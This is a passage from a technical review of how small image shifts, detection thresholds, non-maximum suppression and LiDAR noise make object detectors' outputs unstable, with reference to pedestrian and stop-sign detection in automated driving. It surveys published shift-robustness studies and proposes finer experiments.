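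Since the network, the task and the training positions stayed the same, this is good evidence that downsampling causes the instability. The training data also contributed, because the period matched the spacing of the training positions. But a truly shift-equivariant network would have responded equally at all positions, even if it had been trained on only a few.

The remedies achieved much less on real photographs. Glitzner and colleagues used two standard test sets and shifted the images horizontally by up to 16 pixels in either direction. They measured the gap between the best and the worst result on a combined score for precision and recall:

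| Downsampling | Gap, ICDAR 2013 | Gap, ICDAR 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 12.91 points | 21.69 points |
| With blur | 11.62 points | 18.22 points |
| Average pooling | 11.77 points | 17.61 points |

These gaps of 12.91 and 21.69 points are for the full range of 16 pixels, so they can't be cited as the effect of a one-pixel shift. Glitzner and colleagues give no comparable summary figure for smaller shifts, but they report that the output varies significantly after shifts of one or two pixels, and they show examples in which a one-pixel shift produces a false detection or splits a word into two boxes.

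The remedies closed only 9% to 19% of the gap. The real experiment used random shifts in training, which may have already removed the part of the problem that blurring can easily fix.

### From a score to a missing pedestrian

A network made of convolutions, max-pooling and ReLU steps is continuous, so a small enough change in the pixels changes the score only slightly. The detection threshold can turn that slight change into an abrupt one, because a pedestrian whose score falls just below the threshold disappears from the object list.

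A rough calculation shows how close to the threshold a score has to be for a 1 mm shift to push it across. In the tests on ordinary crops, Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift changed the probability of the top class by about 0.04 on average. Suppose a detector's score behaves similarly, and one pixel corresponds to 17 steps of 1 mm. If the change builds up steadily, each step contributes about 0.002. If the score follows a random walk, each step changes it by about 0.01, which is 0.04 divided by the square root of 17.

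By this estimate, a shift of one millimetre would flip a detection only if the score was within about 0.01 of the threshold. The score of the invented pedestrian in the introductory example changed much faster, by 0.08 per millimetre. The estimate's main figure comes from classifiers, and the estimate assumes that the image changes smoothly. A renderer that takes one sample per pixel breaks that assumption. The score would change faster than estimated if it oscillated over shifts smaller than a pixel.

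Most clearly visible pedestrians score well above the threshold, so a change of 0.01 is unlikely to affect whether they are detected. Pedestrians who score near the threshold are more likely to be distant, partly hidden or unusual, and Azulay and Weiss found the largest changes for unusual pictures.

Non-maximum suppression is a different kind of hazard because a high score doesn't protect against it. Take two people standing close together, each with a box 40 pixels wide and equally tall. If the boxes are offset sideways by d pixels, their overlap is

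IoU = (40 − d) / (40 + d).

An offset of 13.7 pixels between the two people's boxes gives an IoU of 0.49, so the software keeps both boxes under a suppression limit of 0.5. At an offset of 13.0 pixels, the IoU is 0.51 and the software deletes the box with the lower score, even if that score is 0.9. The vehicle's object list then contains one person instead of two.

If the boxes followed the people exactly, a 1 mm step at 20 m would change this IoU by only about 0.002. But the network predicts each edge of a box, and a predicted edge can shift by more than the person moved.

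Suppression can also make a box jump. Suppose two candidate boxes cover the same pedestrian, with scores of 0.81 and 0.80 and positions a few pixels apart. A tiny change can reverse their order, so the software keeps the other box. The detector reports the pedestrian either way, but the tracker may compute a sideways velocity for someone standing still.

To distinguish these effects, a researcher has to save the detector's output before the filters run. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), which had a different purpose, set the threshold of the detector YOLOv8s to 0.001 to keep weak detections that a conventional value would have removed, but it still collected the boxes after suppression. The raw candidates would be more informative in a volatility experiment. With a threshold of 0.5, if the pedestrian's best candidate drops from 0.51 to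 0.49, the threshold caused the miss. If the candidate stays at 0.9 but the pedestrian is missing from the final list, suppression caused it.

### Average precision under one-pixel shifts

Manfredi and Wang published the best-known shift test of complete detectors in 2020. AP is calculated by ranking the boxes from all photographs together, so the shift that most improves the result for one photograph depends on the shifts chosen for the others. Manfredi and Wang could not try every combination, because even two positions for each of 5,000 photographs would give 2 to the power of 5,000 combinations.

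They used a greedy search instead, which makes a choice for each photograph in turn and doesn't revisit earlier choices. They ran it once to find the highest AP and once to find the lowest. A greedy search can miss the true extremes, so the real spread may be larger than the one found.

Every type of detector tested was sensitive to a one-pixel shift. This included one-stage detectors, which predict boxes directly, and two-stage detectors, which first propose regions and then examine each one. Detectors were sensitive whether or not they started from preset box shapes, known as anchors. The 5.1-point spread between RetinaNet's best and worst results was therefore not peculiar to one design.

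Saha and Gokhale (2024) extended this test to newer remedies in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*. They used the one-stage detector RetinaNet and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN on COCO, the standard dataset of everyday photographs. The spread in the table is the difference between the best and worst AP at a required IoU of 0.5.

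| Downsampling | RetinaNet AP | RetinaNet spread | Faster R-CNN AP | Faster R-CNN spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 56.7 | 5.1 | 59.0 | 6.4 |
| Zhang's blur | 55.1 | 3.4 | 58.7 | 4.6 |
| Strongest grid (APS) | 56.7 | 4.6 | 59.4 | 2.2 |
| Learned choice of grid (LPS) | 56.8 | 3.8 | 60.3 | 1.1 |
| Learned mixture of grids (TIPS) | 56.8 | 2.7 | 60.5 | 1.0 |

The figures for max-pooling and blur match those of Manfredi and Wang. In their study, blurring removed a third of the spread for RetinaNet and 28% for Faster R-CNN, but it lowered RetinaNet's accuracy by 1.6 points. None of the remedies they tried, their own or earlier ones, gave full shift equivariance.

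The other three remedies use the choice a stride of two leaves about which values to keep. In two dimensions, the layer can keep any of four interleaved grids, and an ordinary layer always keeps the same one. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which Chaman and Dokmanic invented, keeps the grid with the strongest signal. In the twelve-value example, the two candidates are 010101 and 111111, and APS keeps 111111 for both the original and the shifted row. Saha and Gokhale's own method, TIPS, blends all four grids with learned weights.

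TIPS does best, with a spread of 1.0 for Faster R-CNN. However, identical figures in the first two rows suggest that Saha and Gokhale may have taken them from the older study. If so, part of the improvement could be due to differences in training.

In a second version of their test, Saha and Gokhale used circular shifts, in which the pixels that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other, so no information is lost. Under these shifts, APS made a ResNet-101 classifier on ImageNet 100% consistent, but it only reduced the spread for RetinaNet from 5.4 to 4.5. Something else must therefore contribute to the detector's sensitivity, and Saha and Gokhale didn't identify what it is, though it may lie in the layers that combine several grids or in the steps that produce the final boxes.

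AP also combines missed objects and badly placed boxes in one score, and Borji found that it is very sensitive to badly placed boxes. In the circular test with Faster R-CNN and TIPS, the spread in AP was 0.8 points at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but 2.5 points for the stricter AP that averages over several thresholds. This suggests that the detector found mostly the same objects but placed their boxes less consistently.

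Zou and colleagues measured box consistency more directly with Mask R-CNN, which outputs outlines as well as boxes. They took two random crops of 736 × 736 pixels from an 800 × 800 image, so the shift could be up to 64 pixels. A box in one crop counted as consistent if it had a counterpart in the other with an IoU above 0.9. This was true of 65.1% of the boxes with the ordinary network, 68.8% with Zhang's blur and 69.8% with their adaptive blur. The 0.9 threshold is strict, so many of the remaining boxes may belong to objects that the detector found in both crops.

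Small objects should benefit most from blurring, since a shift of one pixel is a larger fraction of their size. *The Importance of Anti-Aliasing in Tiny Object Detection* (2023) added blurring and another design change to detectors for tiny objects, and set accuracy records on three benchmarks. Higher accuracy does not necessarily make detections of a distant pedestrian steadier.

### What remains in transformer detectors

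DETR, which Facebook AI Research introduced in 2020, replaced much of the older detection pipeline with a transformer. As *Query matching for spatio-temporal action detection with query-based object detector* (2024) explains, a convolutional network first turns the image into features. A set of learned "object queries" then gathers information from these features, and each query produces the box and class of one object. Training discourages two queries from predicting the same object, so DETR needs no non-maximum suppression and doesn't delete one person's box because it overlaps another's with an IoU of 0.51.

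Some detection transformers still use strided layers. According to *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026), the original DETR extracts its features with ResNet50, the network whose instability Zhang measured. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark of how detectors depend on an object's surroundings, includes a Deformable DETR with ResNet50 among its current models. *Container damage detection using advanced computer vision model* (2025) notes that RF-DETR instead uses DINOv2, a vision transformer.

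| Detector | Downsampling | Non-maximum suppression | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN | strided layers | yes | yes |
| DETR with ResNet50 | strided layers | no | yes |
| RF-DETR | square patches | no | yes |
| YOLO26 | strided layers | no | yes |

Some transformer detectors have an additional cut-off. RT-DETR, for instance, starts its queries from a fixed number of the highest-scoring positions in the image, so a tiny change in score can replace one starting position with another.

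A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and converts each into a list of numbers. This operation is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. When a pedestrian moves, the edge of a sleeve can cross from one patch into the next, which changes the content of both.

Vision transformers are more accurate than convolutional classifiers but less consistent when an image shifts. Saha and Gokhale shifted ImageNet images by up to an eighth of their width and height. A ResNet-101 gave the same label to two shifted versions of the same image 89.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 85.2% for Swin-B. Pre-training on a much larger set of images did not make the transformers stable.

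In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) tested the effect of the patch grid alone by running a trained network four times, with the grid offset by zero or half a patch in each direction, then realigning and averaging the outputs. On street scenes from Cityscapes, this raised pixel-labelling accuracy from 52.90 to 53.53 but took about four times the computing time. Averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts reached 53.22. The position of the patch grid therefore affects the output, but the gain is small, the offsets are several pixels, and none of the tests involved a detector.

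Two redesigned transformers go further. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) uses the image's content to determine where the grid begins and also adapts the position encoding. Its classifiers gave identical labels under all tested shifts, which were up to 15 pixels. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested the finest shifts, in steps of a sixth of a pixel, or about 3 mm for the pedestrian at 20 m. Under the worst of these shifts, its classifier was more accurate than the ordinary version and than one with APS, which offers no guarantee for shifts of a fraction of a pixel. The test created the shifts by blending neighbouring pixels, which also softens the picture slightly, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of position.

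### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have repeated Manfredi and Wang's search on YOLO26, RF-DETR or other detectors from 2025 and 2026. Saha and Gokhale's test is the closest recent equivalent, but both detectors it used are older than Manfredi and Wang's study. The results may not carry over to newer detectors, so the figures for RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN shouldn't be taken as estimates for a current vehicle's detector.

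In an unverified report on the user forum of Ultralytics, which develops YOLOv8 and its successors, a user describes shifting images of small defects up or down one pixel at a time, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. The thread is titled *Periodic confidence oscillations under 1px circular vertical shifts in YOLOv8 and RT-DETR*. The confidence score rose and fell with a period of about 32 pixels at the standard input size. Both YOLOv8 and RT-DETR showed the pattern, and the user later found it in YOLO11 and YOLO26. YOLO26 works without non-maximum suppression, so suppression can't be the only cause.

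The user also removed YOLOv8's stride-32 output branch but kept the features that feed it, and the period stayed at 32 pixels. When the user removed the whole stride-32 stage, the main period dropped to 16 pixels. This is the right kind of experiment, and its results fit the aliasing explanation. But it is one person's account, based on images of defects and without published data, so it can't establish how these detectors respond to pedestrians.

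Even at face value, the report describes changes in scores rather than missed objects, since detections almost never dropped out. The user rescaled the score curves before looking for the period, which makes a faint oscillation look as regular as a strong one, and the text doesn't state how large the oscillation was. For the pedestrian at 20 m, the 32-pixel period corresponds to more than half a metre, so an oscillation with only that period would barely change the score over a millimetre.

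Other proposed causes have less support than strides. Saha and Gokhale attribute the inconsistency of vision transformers to the patches, to position encodings that don't reflect a shift, and to attention within fixed windows, but they didn't remove these one at a time. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) measured how five common normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, respond to shifts. Only some preserve equivariance, depending on how they compute the scale. Normalisation layers are therefore a plausible source of instability in detectors, but the study didn't test whether replacing them would make a detector's boxes more stable.

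Blurring is still the natural first remedy to try, and *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) reviews earlier work and again traces the problem to downsampling. The easiest useful experiment on a current detector, however, requires no change to the network. A researcher could shift a set of driving images by fractions of a pixel, save every candidate box before filtering, and count how many pedestrians' scores cross the detection threshold.

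## Experiments that move objects and cameras in simulated scenes

A literature search found no study that moves an object or the camera through a simulated scene in millimetre steps and records a detector's output. The search was limited, so such a study may exist.

Most published experiments move the object or camera in steps of a decimetre to several metres. One benchmark uses tiny camera movements, but it tests a classifier, not a detector. Large steps can't reveal whether a detection appears and disappears every few millimetres, but they do show in which scenes a detector's scores stop changing smoothly with position. A finer test would be most worthwhile in those scenes.

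### Proving that a label survives a tiny camera movement

The MetaRoom benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) comes closest to testing a camera movement of one millimetre. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues proposed it for indoor robots. The camera moves along one axis or turns about another within "tiny perturbation radii", and a network assigns one of 20 labels to the object in view.

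Entrants in the competition write verifiers, programs that try to prove mathematically that a network's output stays the same for every input within given limits. For MetaRoom, the limits for each pixel are the lowest and highest values it takes as the camera moves, computed by projecting a dense 3D point cloud of the room into the camera. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every image within these limits the same label as the image from the starting position, which it classifies correctly.

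A proof of this kind covers every position along the movement, whereas the label could always change between two images in a rendered series, however small the steps.

The limits also include images that no camera movement produces. If a dark object shifts slightly to the right, the pixel at its right edge might darken from 200 to 190 while the pixel at its left edge brightens from 40 to 50. Because the limits apply to each pixel separately, they also include an image with the right pixel at 190 and the left one still at 40, which shows a wider object. So a verifier may find an image within the limits that changes the label even though the network labels every real camera view correctly.

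MetaRoom's images measure 32 × 56 pixels, or 5,376 values across three colour channels. A detector with a 640 × 640 input takes 1,228,800 values and outputs boxes as well as classes. Results on MetaRoom therefore don't show how driving detectors would behave.

### Approaching a stop sign in CARLA

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, by Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the most detailed published account of how scores vary along a driving path. The researchers drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA and ran five detectors on the images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. All five were trained on the COCO photographs and had no special training for CARLA.

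At each distance, Vassilev and colleagues took the five detectors' scores for the sign and replaced any below 0.20 with zero. They used the mean as the group's confidence and the standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. If three detectors give 0.9 and two give zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.44.

This standard deviation measures how much the detectors differ at one position, so it can fail to show volatility. If all five detect the sign at one position and miss it at the next, the standard deviation at the second position is zero, just as it would be if they agreed perfectly that the sign was there. The mean is more useful here because a reader can follow it along the approach.

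The study links the scores to braking through a simple formula. With speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and friction coefficient f, the stopping distance in metres is

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f).

At 48.29 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt, the stopping distance is 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 m. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, it is 50.7 m. The experiments used 25.55 m throughout. An approach counts as safe if the mean score reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign and doesn't fall below 0.75 afterwards.

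The car kept its speed whatever the detectors found, so the "unsafe" rating was calculated from their scores. The criterion for safety is also strict, because if one of the five detectors misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94 to bring the mean up to 0.75. A vehicle that relied on a single detector with a threshold of 0.25 might have braked in time in some of the approaches rated unsafe.

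#### How large the changes were

The changes in these experiments were all far larger than a millimetre. The first set covered 972 scenarios, combining three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of obstruction. Cloud, rain and fog changed in steps of 33 percentage points, and the sun's height changed in steps of 33 degrees. The mildest physical change was an ambulance parked so that it hid a little of the sign. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used weather up to the simulator's maximum and added trees, bushes, graffiti and signs with altered colours and textures. The reported readings along the approach are 1 to 3 m apart.

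In clear weather with nothing in front of the sign, the mean score rose steadily as the car approached, exceeding 0.75 well before the stopping distance. The same happened in many other scenarios. At this spacing, the detectors showed no volatility when they had a clear view of an ordinary sign.

Among the weather settings, dense fog and a low sun impaired detection the most. Even on a clear day, when an ambulance hid part of the sign, the mean was almost zero at the stopping distance and didn't exceed 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 m. A person in the car would also have seen less of the sign, so the late detection has an ordinary explanation.

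With the same ambulance at night in heavy rain, the mean across the five detectors rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 m and passed 0.75 at about 12.55 m. The drop of 0.13 is a total of 0.65 across the five, so a single detector missing the sign could account for all of it. Between 16.55 m and 13.55 m, the sign also grew by 22% in the image and the car's angle to the ambulance changed. These large differences could have changed how much of the sign was visible.

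#### The altered sign

The best evidence of erratic behaviour comes from two approaches to a sign with nothing blocking the view. In both, the researchers had changed the sign's contrast, texture and colour. The sun was high in one approach and 10 degrees below the horizon in the other.

| Distance to the sign | Mean score, sun at 75° | Mean score, sun at −10° |
|---|---|---|
| 40.55 m | 0.65 | 0.65 |
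| 37.55 m | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| During the first drop | 0.15 (at 31.55 m) | 0.20 (at 28.55 m) |
| 25.55 m (stopping distance) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 19.55 m | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16.55 m | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| About 8 m | steadily high | steadily high |

With the sun high and the weather clear, the five detectors' mean score fell from 0.65 at 34.55 m to 0.15 at 31.55 m. Those three metres take about 0.22 seconds to drive at this speed, and the sign grew by only about 10% in the image. The five scores fell by a total of 2.5, and no score can fall by more than 1, so at least three detectors must have lowered their scores over this distance.

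This result shows that a detector's score can drop substantially while the object gets larger in the image and nothing hides it. It is only weak evidence about millimetre-scale changes, because an altered sign is more like an adversarial change than ordinary traffic, and the score may have fallen gradually over the three metres or reversed many times without anyone recording it.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude from the second approach that even small changes in the sun's height can have a profound effect, but the comparison doesn't support this. The two sun settings differ by 85 degrees, yet the scores change in much the same way, with a collapse at around 30 m and a second dip at 16.55 m. The altered sign explains the dips better than the sun does. They attribute the results of the second approach to glare, but a sun below the horizon can't shine into the camera, and elsewhere they use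 the same setting to represent night.

#### Two drives on a real road

The researchers also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. They ran the same five detectors on the camera images while a human driver stayed in control.

In the drive at 10 mph, the mean score rose above 0.75 at about 28 m and stayed high until about 12 m. At about 10 m it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, so at least four of the five detectors lowered their scores. It was above 0.75 again at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. The driver was slowing to about 5 mph, so the drop probably lasted between one and two seconds. In the drive at 25 mph, all five detectors gave the same wrong answer at first. The mean score stayed near zero until the car was within the stopping distance of 19 m, and rose above 0.75 just before 13 m.

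The sudden loss at 10 mph is important because it happened with a real camera, so a renderer could not have caused it. Its cause is uncertain. The person may have covered more of the sign from the camera's angle as the car came closer. There was only one drive at each speed, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of an effect of speed.

Vassilev and colleagues regretted that testing every combination of weather and obstruction prevented them from using finer steps. Testing one metre of road in 1 mm steps would require 1,000 images for each of the 972 scenarios, or 972,000 in total. A detector that processes 20 images a second would need about 13.5 hours, plus rendering time. Testing the same distance in only the handful of scenarios with sudden drops would take a few minutes of detector time.

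### Moving one car around a scene

Earlier experiments moved an object and kept the camera still. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) pasted a picture of a Honda Civic onto a photograph of a country road. Their software moved the car sideways or into the distance, shrinking it towards the vanishing point to keep the perspective plausible. They made 1,000 images and chose the car's positions with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random choice.

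In tests limited to one car on one background, the detector SqueezeDet generally gave high scores and accurate boxes, but it had a blind spot when the car was in the middle distance on the right. YOLO had a blind spot on the far left, and its scores also fell as the car moved away. Each blind spot was a cluster of poor results at neighbouring positions, so each detector failed consistently within a region.

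If a thousand test positions are spread evenly over a stretch of road 7 m wide and 40 m long, neighbouring positions are about half a metre apart. An experiment with that spacing could find a blind spot the size of a car but not one the width of a finger.

Dreossi and colleagues also proposed a way to save rendering time by choosing each new position in the light of earlier results. Their method fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For each untested position u, the model gives an expected score μ(u) and an uncertainty σ(u), and the software next renders the position with the lowest value of

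μ(u) − √β · σ(u).

A larger β sends the search to unexplored positions, and a smaller one keeps it near known low scores. The model assumes that the score varies smoothly with position, plus random noise. This assumption is sensible for finding blind regions. But if a detector's score jumps every few millimetres, the model will probably treat the jumps as noise, and the search will miss what a volatility test is meant to find.

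#### The neighbourhood of one failure

*Scenic* (2018) introduced a programming language for describing random traffic scenes and used it to vary a scene in which a detector had failed. A version of SqueezeDet, trained on 4,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, detected three cars in a scene from the game that showed one car from behind. The researchers then generated several kinds of variations on that scene, with 150 of each kind.

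| What varied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3% | 100% |
| Background | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Small noise in position, heading and colour | 62.8% | 100% |
| Any position and angle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% | 100% |

The detector found the real car in every image with small noise, but the two phantom cars appeared in some images and not in others. If precision was calculated over the boxes from all 150 images, 62.8% corresponds to about 89 false boxes, or 0.6 per image, compared with two in the original image. A vehicle could brake unnecessarily in response to a phantom car that appears intermittently.

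Almost any change would have produced part of this improvement, because the researchers chose the scene for the detector's poor performance on it, and the detector was likely to do better on neighbouring scenes on average. Still, its precision was 62.8% on the neighbours and 83.1% on the general test set, so the area around the failure was also difficult.

The noise command in *Scenic* has a default standard deviation of 1, and the language measures distances in metres. Unless the researchers chose a much lower setting, the car moved by far more than millimetres. The colour changed at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of position.

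### Regions where detectors keep missing objects

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that position affects detection in street scenes. The researchers used an image generator to paint unusual objects into photographs of real streets, then tested four open-vocabulary detectors, including Grounding DINO, and the older Faster R-CNN. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text prompt describes, such as "object on the street", instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

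The researchers first replaced the real object in each of 179 photographs with 20 different generated ones. A few scenes accounted for a large share of the misses, whatever the object was. When the researchers repeated this with other generator settings, they got nearly the same ranking of difficult scenes, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the four sets. The rankings correlated less strongly with misses of the original objects, at 0.44 to 0.61.

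Each scene had its objects in fixed positions, so either the scene or the positions could have affected detection. To separate the two effects, Mütze and colleagues picked several scenes and made 2,000 copies of each, with an object placed at a random point on or near the road in each copy. They drew heat maps of where Grounding DINO detected or missed the object, using a detection threshold of 0.2.

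The misses clustered by location. In one scene, the detector usually found objects at the original place but had great difficulty with those in the lower right corner. In scenes where it usually missed objects at the original place, it found them reliably elsewhere on the same road. The clusters remained when the generator was restricted to robots, although no two robots looked exactly alike.

The generator may paint less convincing objects in some parts of a picture, which may explain some misses. But that alone wouldn't explain why the difficult regions differed between detectors, or why they moved for one detector when the researchers changed the prompt. In the earlier test with fixed places, Grounding DINO missed 16% of 3,539 objects when the prompt was "object" and 54% on the same images when it was "something on the street".

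Blind regions are almost the opposite of volatile ones. A detector that misses everything in one corner has a flip rate of zero there, like the invented detector A, which always missed the same pedestrian.

The experiment couldn't have measured volatility, even though some placements were close together. If the road fills 700,000 pixels of the photograph, 2,000 random placements are on average about nine pixels from their nearest neighbour, and some pairs are closer. But each placement had a newly generated object, so a difference between two neighbours' results may be due to the object rather than the change in position. In addition, the objects' boxes were 100 × 130 pixels, and a map built from overlapping boxes of that size blurs any finer pattern.

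The border of a blind region is a reasonable place to look for volatility, because the score has to cross the detection threshold somewhere between a region where the detector finds an object and one where it doesn't. A researcher could move one unchanged object across that border in 1 mm steps and see whether the detection changes once or many times.

### Changing the pose and moving the camera

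Rotating an object can also change how a model labels it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) rendered 3D models of familiar objects, such as school buses, in random orientations and positions. The classifier Inception-v3 mislabelled 97% of the range of poses, even for objects it recognised in their usual pose. Of the poses it mislabelled, 75.5% also caused errors in YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs.

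The 97% isn't an error rate for traffic, because a bus takes most of those poses only in a serious accident. Slight rotations could also change a correct label, and this finding is closer to volatility. But those rotations are measured in degrees, and turning a 12 m bus about its centre by a single degree moves each end by about 105 mm.

The most suggestive result on camera movement comes from real images. *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision* studied how a robot could choose better viewpoints. To decide how densely to photograph a room, the researchers moved a camera past household objects and measured how much a detector's score changed over different distances. For most objects, the score changed about as much over 30 cm as over 10 or 20 cm.

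The researchers wanted to know whether photographs 30 cm apart would be dense enough, but their result is also relevant to volatility. A score that drifted steadily in one direction would change three times as much over 30 cm as over 10 cm, and one that followed a random walk would change about 1.7 times as much. A change that hardly grows with distance suggests that much of the variation is already present within the first 10 cm, with the score going up and down locally instead of drifting.

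Camera noise and motion blur can have the same effect, because they change the detector's score between any two frames, however close together. A control recording from a stationary camera would separate this from the effect of movement, just as rendering the same scene repeatedly does in a simulator.

The same camera movement also shifts objects further in the image indoors, because they are closer. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm sideways shifts an object 2 m away by 50 pixels. For a pedestrian 20 m from a driving camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the same shift requires a sideways movement of about 83 cm. Even if the result carries over to driving, it implies only that scores may vary substantially within less than a metre.

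### What a 99.3% detection rate leaves open

In contrast to these failures, *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports a very high success rate for an ordinary detector, D-FINE-X. The researchers inserted computer-generated pedestrians and cars into images from real drives to test whether driving networks would brake for them. A network might fail to brake because the inserted object looks too artificial to recognise, so they ran D-FINE-X on the images to check for this.

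Each of 4,273 scenes had three versions, with a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. In each version, the object appeared at four distances, where the vehicle's front bumper would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds later. The object was visible in the front camera in all but 158 of the resulting 51,276 samples. A detection counted if it had the right class, a score of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object, and did not also appear in the original image. D-FINE-X found the object in 99.3% of cases and missed it in roughly 360.

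The detection rate was lowest for distant pedestrians in the part of the benchmark that has more night scenes and uses a wide-angle camera, which makes objects appear smaller. In that part, the detector found 95.7% of standing pedestrians at the two-second position. Most misses involved objects that were poorly lit or only partly in the picture.

This is good evidence that a current detector rarely misses a nearby, clearly visible pedestrian. It doesn't show how stable the detections are, because a hit rate is an average, like the accuracy figures that Tung and colleagues criticised.

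Detectors with the same hit rate can have different flip rates. Suppose a researcher tests a detector in 1,000 scenes, at 1,000 positions spaced 1 mm apart in each scene, and it finds the pedestrian 99.3% of the time. It may miss the pedestrian at every position in seven scenes and at none in the rest, which gives a flip rate of zero. Or it may miss the pedestrian at every other position in 14 scenes, so that the detection flips at every step in those scenes.

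The hit rate limits how common flips can be, because each miss can cause at most two flips, one when the detection disappears and one when it returns. If a 99.3% hit rate held on a grid of 1 mm steps, at most about 1.4% of neighbouring pairs could flip overall. For the hardest group, with a hit rate of 95.7%, the limit would be 8.6%. Flips could therefore be frequent only in a small minority of scenes.

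Theodoridis and colleagues didn't test such a grid, and their purpose didn't require one. Neighbouring positions among the four in a scene are half a second of travel apart, or roughly 0.7 to 5.6 m at the vehicles' speeds of 5 to 40 km/h. The objects were also close, at most about 22 m ahead at a steady 40 km/h, and the benchmark left out pedestrians at 50 m, whose scores are more likely to lie near the threshold. A yes-or-no count also doesn't show how many scores were close to the threshold.

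Their compositing software would be a good basis for the missing experiment because it keeps a real photograph identical from one step to the next, except for the pixels of the object and its shadow. The software places the object on a plane that it fits to laser points within 4 m. A researcher would have to fit this plane only once per scene, because a small movement can change which points are used and tilt or lift the object. The software also adds random noise to make the object match the camera, and the researcher would have to reuse the same noise at every position.

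### The smallest step in each study

The table orders the studies by their smallest step and puts those that give no distance last. The spacings for Mütze, Dreossi and Theodoridis are estimates.

| Study | Smallest step | Network tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mütze and colleagues | about 9 pixels between neighbouring placements, with a new object each time | Grounding DINO and other open-vocabulary detectors | Misses cluster in regions that differ between detectors and prompts |
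| *A Dataset for Developing and Benchmarking Active Vision* | 10 cm of camera movement | A detector for household objects | Scores change about as much over 10 cm as over 30 cm |
| Dreossi and colleagues | about 0.5 m | SqueezeDet, YOLO | Each detector has a blind region |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | about 0.7 m | D-FINE-X | Finds 99.3% of nearby inserted objects |
| Vassilev and colleagues | 1 m | YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR, two versions of DETR | Scores rise steadily with a clear view and can drop suddenly for hidden or altered signs |
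| MetaRoom | "tiny" camera movements | Indoor image classifiers | Sets the task of proving that the label stays the same |
| *Scenic* | "small" noise in position, heading and colour | SqueezeDet | Always finds the real car, while phantom cars come and go |
| Alcorn and colleagues | slight rotations, in degrees | Inception-v3, with a transfer test on YOLOv3 | Unusual poses cause errors, and slight rotations can change the label |

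## Experiments that perturb LiDAR point clouds slightly

A LiDAR samples a distant pedestrian far more coarsely than a camera does. If its beams are 0.2 degrees apart both horizontally and vertically, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart at a distance of 50 m. About three columns and ten rows of beams then hit a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall, which gives the detector about 30 points.

When this pedestrian moves 1 mm sideways, nearly every beam hits or misses as before. In each row, the left and right edges of the body each have about a 1 in 175 chance of crossing a beam, so over ten rows, one beam changes about every nine 1 mm steps. At 20 m, the beams are 7 cm apart, and an average of about 0.7 points change per step, out of about 170 on the pedestrian. A changed point can move a long way, because a beam that hit a sleeve may now hit the wall behind it.

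### Sensor noise compared with a 1 mm step

The table compares a 1 mm step with figures from the data sheet for Ouster's *OS2 Long-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar* (2023), a sensor for automated vehicles.

| Property of the sensor | Size | Multiple of a 1 mm step |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference in distance it reports | 1 mm | 1 |
| Error in beam direction (0.01°), at 50 m | 9 mm | 9 |
| Random error in distance (one standard deviation) | 2 to 10 cm | 20 to 100 |
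| Width of a beam (0.09°), at 50 m | about 8 cm | 80 |
| Spacing of columns at the finest setting, at 50 m | 15 cm | 150 |

If each LiDAR point has a random error of 2 cm, two successive scans of a motionless pedestrian differ far more than two noise-free scans would if the pedestrian moved 1 mm between them. Reducing the error of a single point to 1 mm would require averaging 400 measurements, which takes 40 seconds at ten scans a second.

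A simulated LiDAR without noise can isolate the effect of a one-millimetre change in the scene, but on the road the sensor's random error of a few centimetres hides that effect. If a detector is sensitive to that error, its output can change from scan to scan even when nothing in the scene moves.

### Points that cross a cell boundary

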